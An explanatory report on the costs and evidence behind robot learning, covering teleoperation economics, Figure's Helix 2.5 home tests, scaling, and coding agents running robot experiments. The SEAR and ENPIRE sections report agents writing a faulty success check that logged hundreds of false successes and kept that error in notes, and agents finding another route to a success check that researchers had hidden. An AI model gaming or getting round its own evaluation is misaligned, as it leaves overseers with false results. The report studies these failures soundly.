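- An operator costs the employer $30 an hour, including taxes and benefits.
- Half of the paid time produces usable recordings. The rest goes on resets, breaks and failed demonstrations.
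- Each rig runs for two eight-hour shifts, 250 days a year.
- One technician, at $50 an hour, looks after ten operators.
- Maintenance costs 20% of the price of the rigs.

Collecting 100,000 usable hours then takes 200,000 paid hours, which cost $6 million. One rig provides 4,000 paid hours a year, so finishing in a year takes 50 rigs, which cost $2.5 million. Technicians add $1 million and maintenance $0.5 million. The total is $10 million, or $100 per usable hour, excluding office space and the resale value of the rigs.

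| Change to the estimate | Total | Per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 million | $100 |
| Rigs cost $5,000 each | $7.3 million | $73 |
| Operators cost $10 an hour | $6.0 million | $60 |
| Each rig is a $150,000 humanoid | $16.0 million | $160 |
| Only a quarter of paid time is usable | $20.0 million | $200 |

Usable time matters most, because wasting more of it raises every other cost. Lower wages help more than cheaper rigs. A large company can easily afford $10 million, but matching a year of Index uploads, nearly 16 million hours, would cost about $1.6 billion at the same rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an hour of human video is worth less for training than an hour on the robot. Figure plans to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing combined over 12 months.

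### Simulation and generated scenes

An hour of simulation costs far less when the robot doesn't need cameras. Bjelonic and colleagues simulated 4,096 legged robots at once on one graphics processor. If a processor rents for $3 an hour and the simulation runs in real time, simulating one robot for an hour costs less than a tenth of a cent.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and movement that was trained this way. Starting from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, the company trained it by reinforcement learning in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. If they ran in real time, that many environments would produce twice as much data in an hour as the teleoperation dataset above contains.

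Handling objects is harder to practise in simulation, partly because someone has to build the kitchens, drawers and clutter. Jain and colleagues needed 20 minutes of human effort per scene, and at that rate 10,000 scenes would take more than 3,000 hours. AI can do much of this work. A language model can list the objects that belong in a room and suggest where they go. Ordinary code then removes overlaps, and a physics engine lets the objects settle. A planner or a trained policy then attempts the task, and the developer keeps the successful attempts as demonstrations.

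Video models can generate training data too. Nvidia used its Cosmos models to do this for GR00T-N1, a policy for humanoid robots. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), roughly 20 times as many as training GR00T-N1. Generated data can therefore shift spending from operators to computing.

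A thousand generated kitchens vary in layout and lighting but share the simulator's errors, so adding more scenes mainly widens the range of conditions the robot trains on. The useful test of a scene generator is to train two policies, one with its scenes and one without, and compare how well they handle real objects.

### When a robot practises alone

A robot can also collect its own data by attempting a task and training on recordings of its successes. This requires no human operator, but it tends to produce the most data on what the robot already does well. Suppose a robot meets two kinds of cup equally often and picks up one kind 90% of the time and the other 10%. Of the recordings it keeps, 90% will show the easier cup. If it never succeeds with a third kind, it will have no recordings of that kind to train on.

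The cost follows from the success rate. If a robot succeeds in a share p of its attempts, it makes 1/p attempts for each success. Suppose an attempt takes as long as a human demonstration and a success is equally useful from either source. Autonomous practice is then cheaper only when

cost of a robot-hour < p × cost of a teleoperated hour

If an hour of teleoperation costs $100, a robot that collects data on its own and succeeds half the time has to run for less than $50 an hour, including resets and supervision, for its successful data to be cheaper. At a 1% success rate, it has to run for less than $1 an hour.

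Practice is therefore most useful for making a mostly working skill more reliable, and the gains should level off once the robot can consistently do everything it could previously do only sometimes. Reinforcement learning can improve the robot further if it rewards partial progress, and people can demonstrate what to do in cases where the robot keeps failing.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

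The best recent evidence on the value of human video comes from Figure. In September 2026, the company tested whether training on Index could prepare a humanoid for homes it had never entered. Figure ran the test itself, in 30 homes around San Francisco that it had rented for the purpose, according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026).

Figure first trained a model called Helix 2.5 on Index alone. It then adapted the model to three chores with task data from other places, producing one fixed policy for each chore. Figure collected no data in the test homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the task data, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026). An AI model looked for overlaps, and people reviewed its findings. The robot was therefore tested on chores it had trained for, in homes and with objects that were new to it.

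To pass, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed with both pillows and both corners of the duvet in place, depending on the task. There was no partial credit. The robot failed if it ran out of time or if a person had to step in for safety. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in random positions or messed up the bed.

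For comparison, Figure trained a second set of policies with the same network design and the same task data, but without Index:

| Chore | Successes without Index | Successes with Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

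Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although the counts make it 8.3%. Either way, the difference is far too large to be luck, even though several trials took place in each home and so were not fully independent. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿 (ifanr), 2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data. That share can still be a lot of practice, since 1.9% of a million hours of video is 19,000 hours.

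The test's weak point is the comparison policy, which started from random numbers. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text, as many robot policies do. The test therefore shows that pretraining on human video is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual starting point. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 directly with Helix 02. With half the adaptation data, Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 new homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where it had trained. This comparison is more demanding, but the two models also differ in other ways.

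Competitors were less impressed. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law* (极客公园 (GeekPark), 2026) quotes Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, as saying that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Zhao pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and called the results evidence that imitation learning does not generalise.

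Ensslen's conclusion is too strong. A policy that had only memorised its training sites would not go from 8% to 56% in unfamiliar homes. Zhao's objection is stronger, although the whole-task scores understate how well the robot handles each item. If each item were an independent attempt, 62% for four towels would mean about 89% per towel, and 40% for 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy. Sunday reports folding 778 of 785 garments successfully, or 99.1%, in a test that counted each garment separately. At that rate, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. The tests differed in too many ways for a fair ranking, but at 89% per towel, the owner would have to refold about one towel in nine.

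### How much more data would help

Figure also measured what happens as the amount of human video grows. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight times as much Index data, with the model size and the later task training held fixed. With each doubling, the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly. Such a regular relationship is known as a scaling law, and it often has the form

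L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, D the amount of data, L₀ the error that remains however much data there is, and A and α are constants fitted to the results. GeekPark reports that Figure used the three smaller models to predict the error of the largest, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change across the four.

That prediction is accurate, but it covers a short range, and lower prediction error may not mean more finished chores. A policy can predict most movements slightly better and still drop the towel at the same point. Figure has published success rates only with and without Index, so nobody outside the company can plot how success at tidying rooms changes with hours of video.

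How much more data Helix 2.5 needs depends heavily on that missing curve. The model failed in 44% of trials. If each doubling of data cut failures by a fifth, reaching a 1% failure rate would take 17 doublings, or about 130,000 times as much data. If each doubling halved failures, it would take 44 times as much. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times its current scale. To reach a 1% failure rate with 100 times as much data, each doubling would have to cut failures by about 43%.

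Model size also affects how much a robot can learn from more data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes "ossification", in which a model that is too small stops learning from new data. Researchers had seen this in language models with around 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Generalist AI saw it in robot models with around a billion. A company that collects more data but keeps a small model may therefore see little improvement and wrongly conclude that the data is useless.

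The mix of data also affects what a robot learns from people. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that human video helped most when the model had already trained on a wide variety of tasks, scenes and robot bodies. The robots could then do things shown only in the human video, such as sorting objects by a new rule. Simple skills may need less preparation. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned to walk to named places in a home from human video, without robot demonstrations. This is an easier case because the robot doesn't have to copy a human grip.

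### Whether data is really the constraint

Epoch AI found that in August 2025, the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) were trained with about 1% of the computation used for the largest AI models in other fields. It estimated the training computation of 26 manipulation models that had been tested on real robots, then compared the trend among the 14 that were largest for their time with the trend among leading AI models of all kinds.

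The 1% figure overstates the computing used for robot-specific training, because it includes any earlier training on text and images that went into a policy. The largest robot-specific training run that Epoch AI identified used about 10²³ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, the largest model in the comparison, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as much. But the figure leaves out the computing used for simulations and generated data, which can exceed the computing used to train the policy itself. It also omits models with too little public information, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

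The survey stops at July 2025, and robot models have grown since. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes one example from October 2026. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of data items (tokens), so it can't be worked out from a model's size alone. A 50-billion-parameter model would need almost 8 trillion tokens to match even the 2025 trend for robots. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing, but the first of that capacity comes online only in the second half of 2027. The leading models in other fields have grown too, so the gap could now be wider or narrower than 100 times.

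Epoch AI concludes that data is a key constraint. Several laboratories that build robot models also train much larger models for other purposes, so they could spend more on robot models if they expected it to help. This inference is reasonable, but it rests partly on private correspondence with experts and on public commentary. Epoch AI also says hardware limits may play a role. For example, a robot with a weak hand and no sense of touch might not benefit from a larger model even with plenty of data.

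Helix 2.5 supports the data explanation more directly, since performance rose sharply when Figure added human video and kept the network design and task data the same. Pretraining on the video also took extra computing, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of more computing. But without the video, Figure could have used the extra computing only to train longer on the same task data, which usually brings much smaller gains.

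*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five attempts, the painting was strikingly good. This suggests that broad knowledge and the ability to learn from mistakes can replace some task-specific robot data, but painting is slow and forgiving, so the result is weak evidence about fast or delicate work.

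The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that this could go much further. Robot policies currently gain little from each new frontier model, because small models already parse instructions and recognise objects well enough. But frontier models above some level of ability might control robots themselves or greatly improve how policies learn. Progress would then be faster than scaling laws for robot data predict. If a frontier model controlled the robot, the compute gap would also close at once, because Epoch AI counts all the training behind the model that controls a robot.

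The evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits policies that learn mainly by imitation, the method most companies now use to train robots to handle objects. It is still unclear how much it limits robots controlled by a much more capable general model.

### The data flywheel

Many robotics companies expect the data problem to shrink as they sell more robots. Working robots record what they do, and the company picks out the failures, corrects them, and trains the next policy on the result. Better robots attract more customers, whose robots record more data, in a cycle called the data flywheel.

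For now, Figure's robots could supply much less data than its app. The company says it has built more than 350 of its current humanoids. If all of them worked 16 hours a day, they would record about 5,600 hours of data daily. By September 2026, Index was receiving about 50,000 hours of human video a day, about nine times as much. An hour of robot data is more valuable because it includes real commands and forces, but the fleet would have to grow a lot to become the main source.

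*Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Amazon has a million robots and wants to use their experience to train others. A fleet that large records plenty of data, but much of it is repetitive. A robot that carries shelves along the same aisles records very little about gripping, and each new day of the same work adds less. The most useful recordings are the rare ones in which something goes wrong, so Amazon needs a way to find them and someone to show what the robot should have done.

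In December 2026 Amazon unveiled FAR-1, a robotics model that takes several kinds of input. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026), it outperformed several general and specialised models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on certain visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations. Better vision should help a robot, but these scores do not show whether warehouse data has made Amazon's robots better at their work.

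Improvement after deployment doesn't prove that a flywheel works either. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that, within three months of starting to sort parcels, its robots were faster and could handle soft bags and flat envelopes as well as boxes. But engineers normally improve the software during such a period too, and a robot can get better at one site without learning anything that helps at another.

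A convincing test would copy the design of the Helix 2.5 experiment. The company would train the same model with and without the data from its deployed robots, then compare the two versions at sites that had supplied none of that data. Repeating the test as the fleet grew would show whether each extra hour of data still helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 56% to 66%, the company would need about 370 independent trials of each version. It would also have to report how often people stepped in, because a larger fleet that needs as much human help per hour as before has not improved.

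## Letting AI agents run the robot experiments

Even with plenty of data, someone must still decide what to change in a robot's training, run the robot and judge whether the change helped. Engineers do most of this work, but coding agents can now do much of it on real hardware once people have set up the experiment.

### What an agent needs before it can experiment

To work alone on a real robot, a coding agent needs an automatic reset, an automatic score for each trial, limits that prevent damage, and logs that link each result to the change that produced it. If any of these is missing, a person has to stay with the robot, and the agent can only work at that person's pace.

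In ENPIRE, a project by NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, agents wrote most of this machinery. One task was to push a graphics processor into a thin socket on a motherboard. The reset routine locates the board and the socket in the camera image, pulls the processor out, uses the gripper's motor torque to check that the grip is firm, and passes the part from one arm to the other.

To create a score, people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the scoring had to be. An agent then tried different image crops, thresholds and object descriptions, and tested each version on recordings kept out of training. The score for inserting a pin combines the camera views, the gripper's height and the estimated force.

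The grippers also had a force cap, so a misaligned pin would stall the arm instead of breaking something. Each run saved its data in a separate folder, which kept the results of different ideas apart.

An incomplete reset can waste most of a run. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Anthropic's Opus 5 that was learning to spell a word with letter blocks. In the fourth hour it knocked the S off the table, and it later lost the E and the R too. A person could have put the S back in seconds. The agent wrote in its description of the scene that the word could no longer be completed, but it still spent the last 7.5 of its 12 hours on the task.

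### How a faulty score teaches the wrong behaviour

Another Opus 5 agent in SEAR had to write its own success check for simulated tasks. It calibrated the check on 16 attempts. Three of these were failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The check therefore worked on those 16 attempts, but it could not detect when an object had moved to the wrong place. The check later reported 699 successes, 91% of which were wrong.

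The agent used the check to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. It also saved the false result in its notes, and the error carried over to every later session. The run's final score was 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without that check scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

Ready-made AI judges also make mistakes. Luo and colleagues cite FailBench, which tested how well 13 AI models judge robot attempts from images. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact.

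Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 20 of 100 trials. The judge accepts about 15 of the 20 successes but also 18 of the 80 failures. More than half of the accepted recordings are failures, and a policy that imitates them will learn to repeat the mistakes. Once the policy succeeds 80% of the time, only 7% of the accepted recordings are failures. A weak judge therefore does the most harm early in training, when the policy fails most of its trials.

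Consistent scoring errors are worse than random ones because training reinforces them. If a camera check counts any lifted object as a success, a robot can learn to lift faster by squeezing so hard that it damages the object.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a training reward is not an independent check, because improving the policy and the reward together can raise the score without any real improvement. ENPIRE's agents therefore could not edit the resets or scores once people had approved them. This stops agents from making the test easier, but it doesn't fix a test that was already wrong when people approved it.

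It is also hard to lock agents out of a test. In a pilot for SEAR, the researchers tried to hide the simulator's own success check from the agents, but within a single session, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both found another way to call it.

### ENPIRE's four modules and four tasks

ENPIRE, published in June 2026, divides the work into four modules. The environment module handles resets, scoring and safety limits. The rollout module runs a policy on one or more robots and records what happens. The policy improvement module trains or rewrites the policy. In the evolution module, agents read the logs and the research literature, choose what to try next, and change the training code.

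The setup had eight identical stations, each with two six-jointed arms, cameras, a computer with one graphics processor, and its own coding agent. The agents shared code and results through Git, a system for tracking changes to software, and could copy one another's ideas without asking a person.

Xiao and colleagues set four main tasks:

- Push a T-shaped block onto a matching outline without gripping it.
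- Insert pins into holes 4 mm wide.
- Seat a graphics processor in its socket.
- Pick up scissors and cut the tail off a zip tie.

The researchers compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6. In the simulated version of the block task, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long.

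Seeing images helped Codex only modestly on an easier version of the real block task. It first succeeded after 55 minutes when it could look at images directly, and after 72 minutes when it had to rely on logs and on code that extracted positions from the images. With a separate tool that described images in words, it took 99 minutes because the repeated calls slowed it down.

### One success curve, idea by idea

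For pin insertion, Xiao and colleagues published the history of one team of agents, which tried more than 80 ideas in a little over three hours. Most made no difference. The published curve tracks the best success rate that each agent had reached so far, averaged over the team, and marks these steps:

| Step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mix human demonstrations into reinforcement learning on the robot | 3.8 |
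| Penalise the policy for straying from the demonstrations | 10.8 |
| "Re-evaluate" | 12.5 |
| Adjust the strength of that penalty | 0.4 |
| Halve the batch size, the number of examples per training update | 0.9 |
| Compensate for the arm's controller | 1.3 |

The penalty was the most valuable idea. In its usual form, the policy π maximises

Q(s, π(s)) − λ × |π(s) − a|²

where Q is the predicted reward in situation s, a is the action in the demonstration, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, training can push the policy towards unfamiliar actions whose predicted reward is too high. With it, the policy stays close to movements that are known to work and improves on them gradually.

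The largest step needs more caution, because its label suggests that the agents retested policies rather than changing them. A curve that plots the best score so far can rise through luck alone. If a policy truly succeeds 85% of the time and an agent tests it five times, with 50 trials each time, the best of the five scores will average about 91%.

### What the 99% success rate means

The abstract of the ENPIRE paper gives a success rate of 99%, and the project's website calls it "99% pass@8". In software testing, pass@8 usually means at least one success in eight independent attempts. By that definition, a policy that works only 44% of the time would qualify, because

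1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ ≈ 0.99

ENPIRE instead measures the chance of completing the task within one continuous run that allows eight retries, with the robot making each retry after seeing how the last attempt failed. The attempts aren't independent, so the 44% figure is only an illustration. The true first-try rate could be lower if the robot corrects itself well after a miss. It could also be close to 99% if the robot always fails from a few starting positions but nearly always succeeds on the first try from the others.

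Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery matters in real work, which is reasonable for a task like inserting a pin, where the robot can try again. But retries take time, and a robot can't retry after cutting the wrong thing or dropping a glass. The 99% figure therefore shows that the policies eventually finish these tasks, not that they rarely make mistakes.

### What eight robots bought

In separate runs, Xiao and colleagues compared teams of one, four and eight agents, with one robot per agent. The last two columns below show the time multiplied by the number of robots.

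| Task | Time, one agent | Time, eight agents | Robot-hours, one agent | Robot-hours, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the T-shaped block | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Inserting pins | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | over 1.5 | about 5 |

Eight times as many robots made the search a little over twice as fast. Each robot also spent a smaller share of its time running experiments, because the agents spent more time reading and summarising one another's work. Token use (the amount of text the models read and wrote) grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. As the team grew, the total tokens needed to reach a successful policy rose much faster than the time needed fell.

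A company in a hurry might accept that trade. But forecasting robot progress by counting robots or agents would overestimate the speed-up, at least for teams that search for a solution to a single task. The loss should be smaller for eight agents working on eight different tasks, because they would have less need to read one another's notes.

People still chose the tasks, built and maintained the stations, supplied the basic training code, recorded the examples for the scores, and reviewed the resets until they worked. The paper's acknowledgments list five people who operated the fleet. The times in the table begin after this preparation, and a team has to repeat at least part of it for each new task.

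Some experience did carry over. After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what had worked, and agents that received it later achieved a high success rate on the graphics processor task. Nobody ran that task without the summary, so how much it helped is unknown.

### SEAR tests whether the agents really learn

A robot's success rate can rise even if its agent has learned nothing useful. SEAR, published in October 2026 by researchers at Luma AI, tested seven language models on 330 simulated and five physical tasks, with a control for each of five other explanations:

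| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent simply made more attempts | Compare one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long |
| The agent had seen the test before | Score it on starting positions it never saw |
| The agent used information a real robot lacks | Have a separate judge run the finished policy |
| The agent had more time | Give every method the same development time |
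| The agent was lucky | Repeat the whole simulated experiment, usually three times |

Most of the agents wrote ordinary programs that called tools for vision and movement. An agent could keep a library of code and written notes from one task to the next.

Whether one long session worked better than several short ones depended on the model. On RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with one two-hour session and 48.5% with the best of three 40-minute sessions, so the longer session didn't help. Kimi K3 scored 30.1% with the long session and 6.4% with the short ones. GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes and Kimi K3 after 88, so a 40-minute session usually ended before Kimi K3 had succeeded once.

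Repeating the runs showed that much of the apparent benefit of a library was luck. Wang and colleagues took 276 cases in which a model had failed a task completely in two runs without a library. When the model then had a library, it had some success in 32.5% of runs, compared with 22.5% when it tried a third time without one. About two-thirds of the successes with a library would therefore have happened anyway.

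The libraries still helped overall, but the effect depended on what they contained. GPT-5.6 Sol's RoboLab score fell from 46.9% to 42.4% when it used its own library, but rose to 60.6% with one that Opus 5 had written. GPT-5.6 Sol's library contained mostly recipes for locating particular objects, and the model kept reusing numbers from old tasks even after they had failed on new ones. The most widely reusable items were general routines for gripping and moving.

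Programs also did worse the more the test differed from what the agent had practised. Opus 5's programs averaged 87.8% on new starting positions for familiar tasks and 59.7% when the scene or the robot's hardware changed. On new tasks, they averaged 33.3% in the same simulator and 28.7% in a different one.

### Practice and testing on real arms

On the physical robots, each agent practised a task for up to 12 hours and also had to learn how to reset it. Practice on most tasks ended early after ten successes in a row. A person then set up new scenes, and the agent's finished program ran on ten of them. In a separate experiment, two of the models controlled the robot live on five of them. The scores below are percentages, with half marks for partial success. For stacking, they show the average tower height out of ten blocks.

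| Task | Fable 5.1, program | GPT-6 Astra, program | Opus 5, program | Fable 5.1, live | GPT-6 Astra, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a bowl | 70 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Stand a cup upright | 70 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Stack blocks | 71 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 60 |
| Spell a word | 40 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Average | 70 | 41 | 36 | 66 | 88 |

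Astra did far better when it could look at the scene before each command, and it noticed and corrected a mistake in at least 9 of its 25 live runs. But live control took a median of 12.8 minutes per run, compared with 3.8 for a finished program. Each result comes from one practice run per model, so small differences mean little.

Practice results did not reliably predict test results. Six programs reached ten successes in a row in practice, but only one of them succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in only four. The scenes the agents reset for themselves in practice were too easy. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts with the T-shaped block required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. ENPIRE's robots also reset their own scenes, so its results warrant caution too.

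Wang and colleagues audited 116 failed or partial results and found no scene that was physically impossible. In 87 cases, the program had stopped at a limit or followed a rule that the agent had chosen, often after a single mishap during practice. Fable 5.1, for example, limited its reach to 49 cm, although tilting the gripper would have extended it to 56 cm. An agent that periodically retested its rules might avoid many of these failures.

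The robots were carrying out attempts for only 34% to 42% of the session time, so faster models could shorten the work considerably, even with the same arms.

### Learning from corrections on the job

A robot can also improve while it does useful work, if people step in when it makes a mistake. RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a policy on both the robot's own experience and these corrections. It relies on a quantity called the advantage:

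A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the robot can usually expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a there. If a grasp normally succeeds 60% of the time from some position, and a small turn of the wrist raises that to 80%, the turn's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is 0.2. The policy learns which actions have a high or low advantage, and the developers ask it for the better ones when the robot is deployed, so it can learn from bad attempts without copying them.

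Luo and colleagues describe an experiment called PLD that isolated the benefit of showing a robot how to recover from its own mistakes. Two specialist policies learned to pick up a cube every time, and each supplied 200 successful recordings to train a general policy. The general policy succeeded in 30 of 30 trials when trained on the set that included recoveries from the awkward corner positions it tended to reach, and in 16 of 30 when trained on the set without them.

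Newer methods also make better use of each correction. One method reached 99% success at plugging in a USB connector after half an hour of practice on the real robot, while an earlier method needed about five hours to reach 100%. Both need a person to watch and take over, which limits how many robots can learn this way at once.

### Four claims about self-improvement

RECAP improves a policy with a training recipe that people designed, while ENPIRE's agents rewrite the recipe. In recursive self-improvement, the system would also get better at rewriting recipes. This affects forecasts because a fixed process often runs into diminishing returns, while one that improves itself might keep going or even speed up.

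Luo and colleagues, whose survey appeared in October 2026, separate four claims that people often run together. Each one needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison that would establish it | Evidence on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| The robot behaves better | The same test before and after an update | Many controlled studies |
| Earlier experience helps later learning | Two identical learners, only one of which receives the saved data, skills or notes | Some controlled studies, such as PLD |
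| The learning procedure is better | Two identical learners, one taught by the old procedure and one by the new | A few studies of single parts of a procedure |
| The improver is better | The old and new improver each write procedures for new failures | No controlled study |

The improver is whatever revises the learning procedure, such as an engineer, a search program or a coding agent. If a robot keeps missing a cup, adding a corrected grasp to its data changes its policy. The rule that decides which failed grasps to correct is part of the learning procedure, so changing it is the improver's job. The improver itself gets better only if what it learned from changing that rule helps it write better rules for other failures.

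The RLER study provides good evidence for the third claim. Between rounds of training, it updated the model that scored the robot's attempts. Success rose from 64% to 84% on one real-world task and from 60% to 86% on another. These gains were 8 to 12 points larger than when the scoring model stayed the same.

Luo and colleagues found no physical study that isolates a recursive gain, in which a system becomes better at making improvements. Several systems keep notes, such as ENPIRE's summary of the pin task, or revise their own tools, but without the comparison that would show whether this produced such a gain. PhysEvo comes closest in design because its agent edits the tools it uses to diagnose failures. It succeeded in 84% of 25 trials on a real arm, but nobody has run the same agent without letting it edit those tools.

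*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale, whose top level also requires identical starting learners, equal resources and independent tests.

Software researchers have already run a comparison of this kind with a system called HyperAgents, in which an agent designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. The agent's median score was 0.372 when it could revise its own method of improvement and 0.213 when it could not. Such tests are much harder on a physical robot, because each repair in an improver's record requires at least one round of training and physical trials.

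### A two-round test for recursion

Luo and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the improver in two rounds. It would start with an improver that has already repaired some failures and saved what it learned.

1. In the first round, researchers run two copies of the improver, one with the saved knowledge and one without. Both receive the same new failures and write a learning procedure for each. Identical policies then train under these procedures with equal resources, and an independent test scores them. If the copy with the knowledge produces better policies, the earlier repairs have made it a better improver.
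2. In the second round, that better improver receives a new set of repair records and revises itself. It does this once with its saved knowledge and once without. The version revised with the knowledge must then produce better policies than both the version revised without it and the improver as it was before the revision.

The second round needs the extra comparison because an agent might improve itself using only the new records and its original abilities. That improvement would be useful, but it would not show that earlier improvements had helped produce it.

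ENPIRE's figures allow a rough estimate of the robot time this test needs. If each of the four versions of the improver worked on ten new failures and took 1.5 hours per failure on one robot, the searches would take 60 robot-hours. Testing each of the 40 resulting policies in fifty one-minute trials would add about 33. SEAR's results varied enough between identical runs that researchers should run everything at least three times. Three runs would take about 280 robot-hours, or 35 hours on a fleet of eight robots.

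A well-equipped laboratory could afford that. The estimate leaves out the earlier repairs that supply the improver's memory, and the work of building a reliable reset and score for each of the ten tasks. In ENPIRE, people still had to help build the resets and scores, so that work may well be the larger cost.

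## Hardware limits and how far AI can shorten development

Coding agents can improve a policy within hours, but a better policy can't make a motor stronger or stop a finger joint from wearing out. Engineers improve these parts by designing, building and testing new versions. AI speeds up design more than building or testing, so the time it can save depends on how much of the remaining work requires physical tests.

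### Stronger hands that still wear out

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an essay on how quickly capable robots would follow very capable AI, cites load limits of 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, compared with about 20 kg in each hand for an average man. The robot figures are out of date, as *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) lists a hand that its maker rates for 30 kg. The table gives makers' figures from Pei and from Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026).

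| Hand | Driven joints | Weight | Strength | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | – | over 3 kg per finger | about $930 |
| Linkerbot O30 | 20 | 740 g | 30 kg load | – |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | under 600 g | about 15 N at a fingertip | about $16,000 |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | 21 | – | 70 N grip | – |
| Sharpa W02 | 21 | under 750 g | 20 N at a fingertip | – |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | 620 g | – | about $6,500 |
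| Pantheon Hand 20 | – | 290 g | 500 N grip | – |

These measures of strength aren't interchangeable. A hand that presses on each side of a smooth object with a force N can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the force is 70 newtons and μ is 0.5, the limit is 70 newtons, or about 7 kg. The same hand could carry more if the object hung from its bent fingers. A hand's weight can also understate the load on the arm. The Pantheon hand, for example, keeps its motors outside the hand, so the arm has to carry them too.

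The best robot hands now have about as many independent movements as a human hand, 20 to 22 according to Gasgoo. More joints would probably add little. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 driven joints gripped stably 15% to 38% more often than simpler ones, with diminishing returns beyond 23.

Durability is a bigger problem. Pei reports that leading robot hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, while a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that pace a hand would reach its rating in one to two months. Pei warns that this doesn't show how often hands need replacing, because makers test under different loads and define failure differently. But people in the industry describe similar lifetimes. Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a Chinese maker of robot hands, says that costly many-jointed hands last a few weeks to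 two or three months in continuous factory work (杨, 2026, *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*).

Small parts wear quickly because they concentrate the load. Halving every dimension of a gear tooth cuts its contact area to a quarter, so the same force produces four times the pressure. Tendons, the cables that pull the fingers in many designs, also stretch and rub. Zhang's company has responded with a tendon that a technician can replace in three minutes, which reduces the cost of wear but doesn't prevent it.

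### Touch

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Inference Magazine compared this with robot hands that had 17 and 94 sensors. Xiaomi's current hand has 1,500 sensing points, about a tenth of the human number, and PaXini's DexH13 has 1,140.

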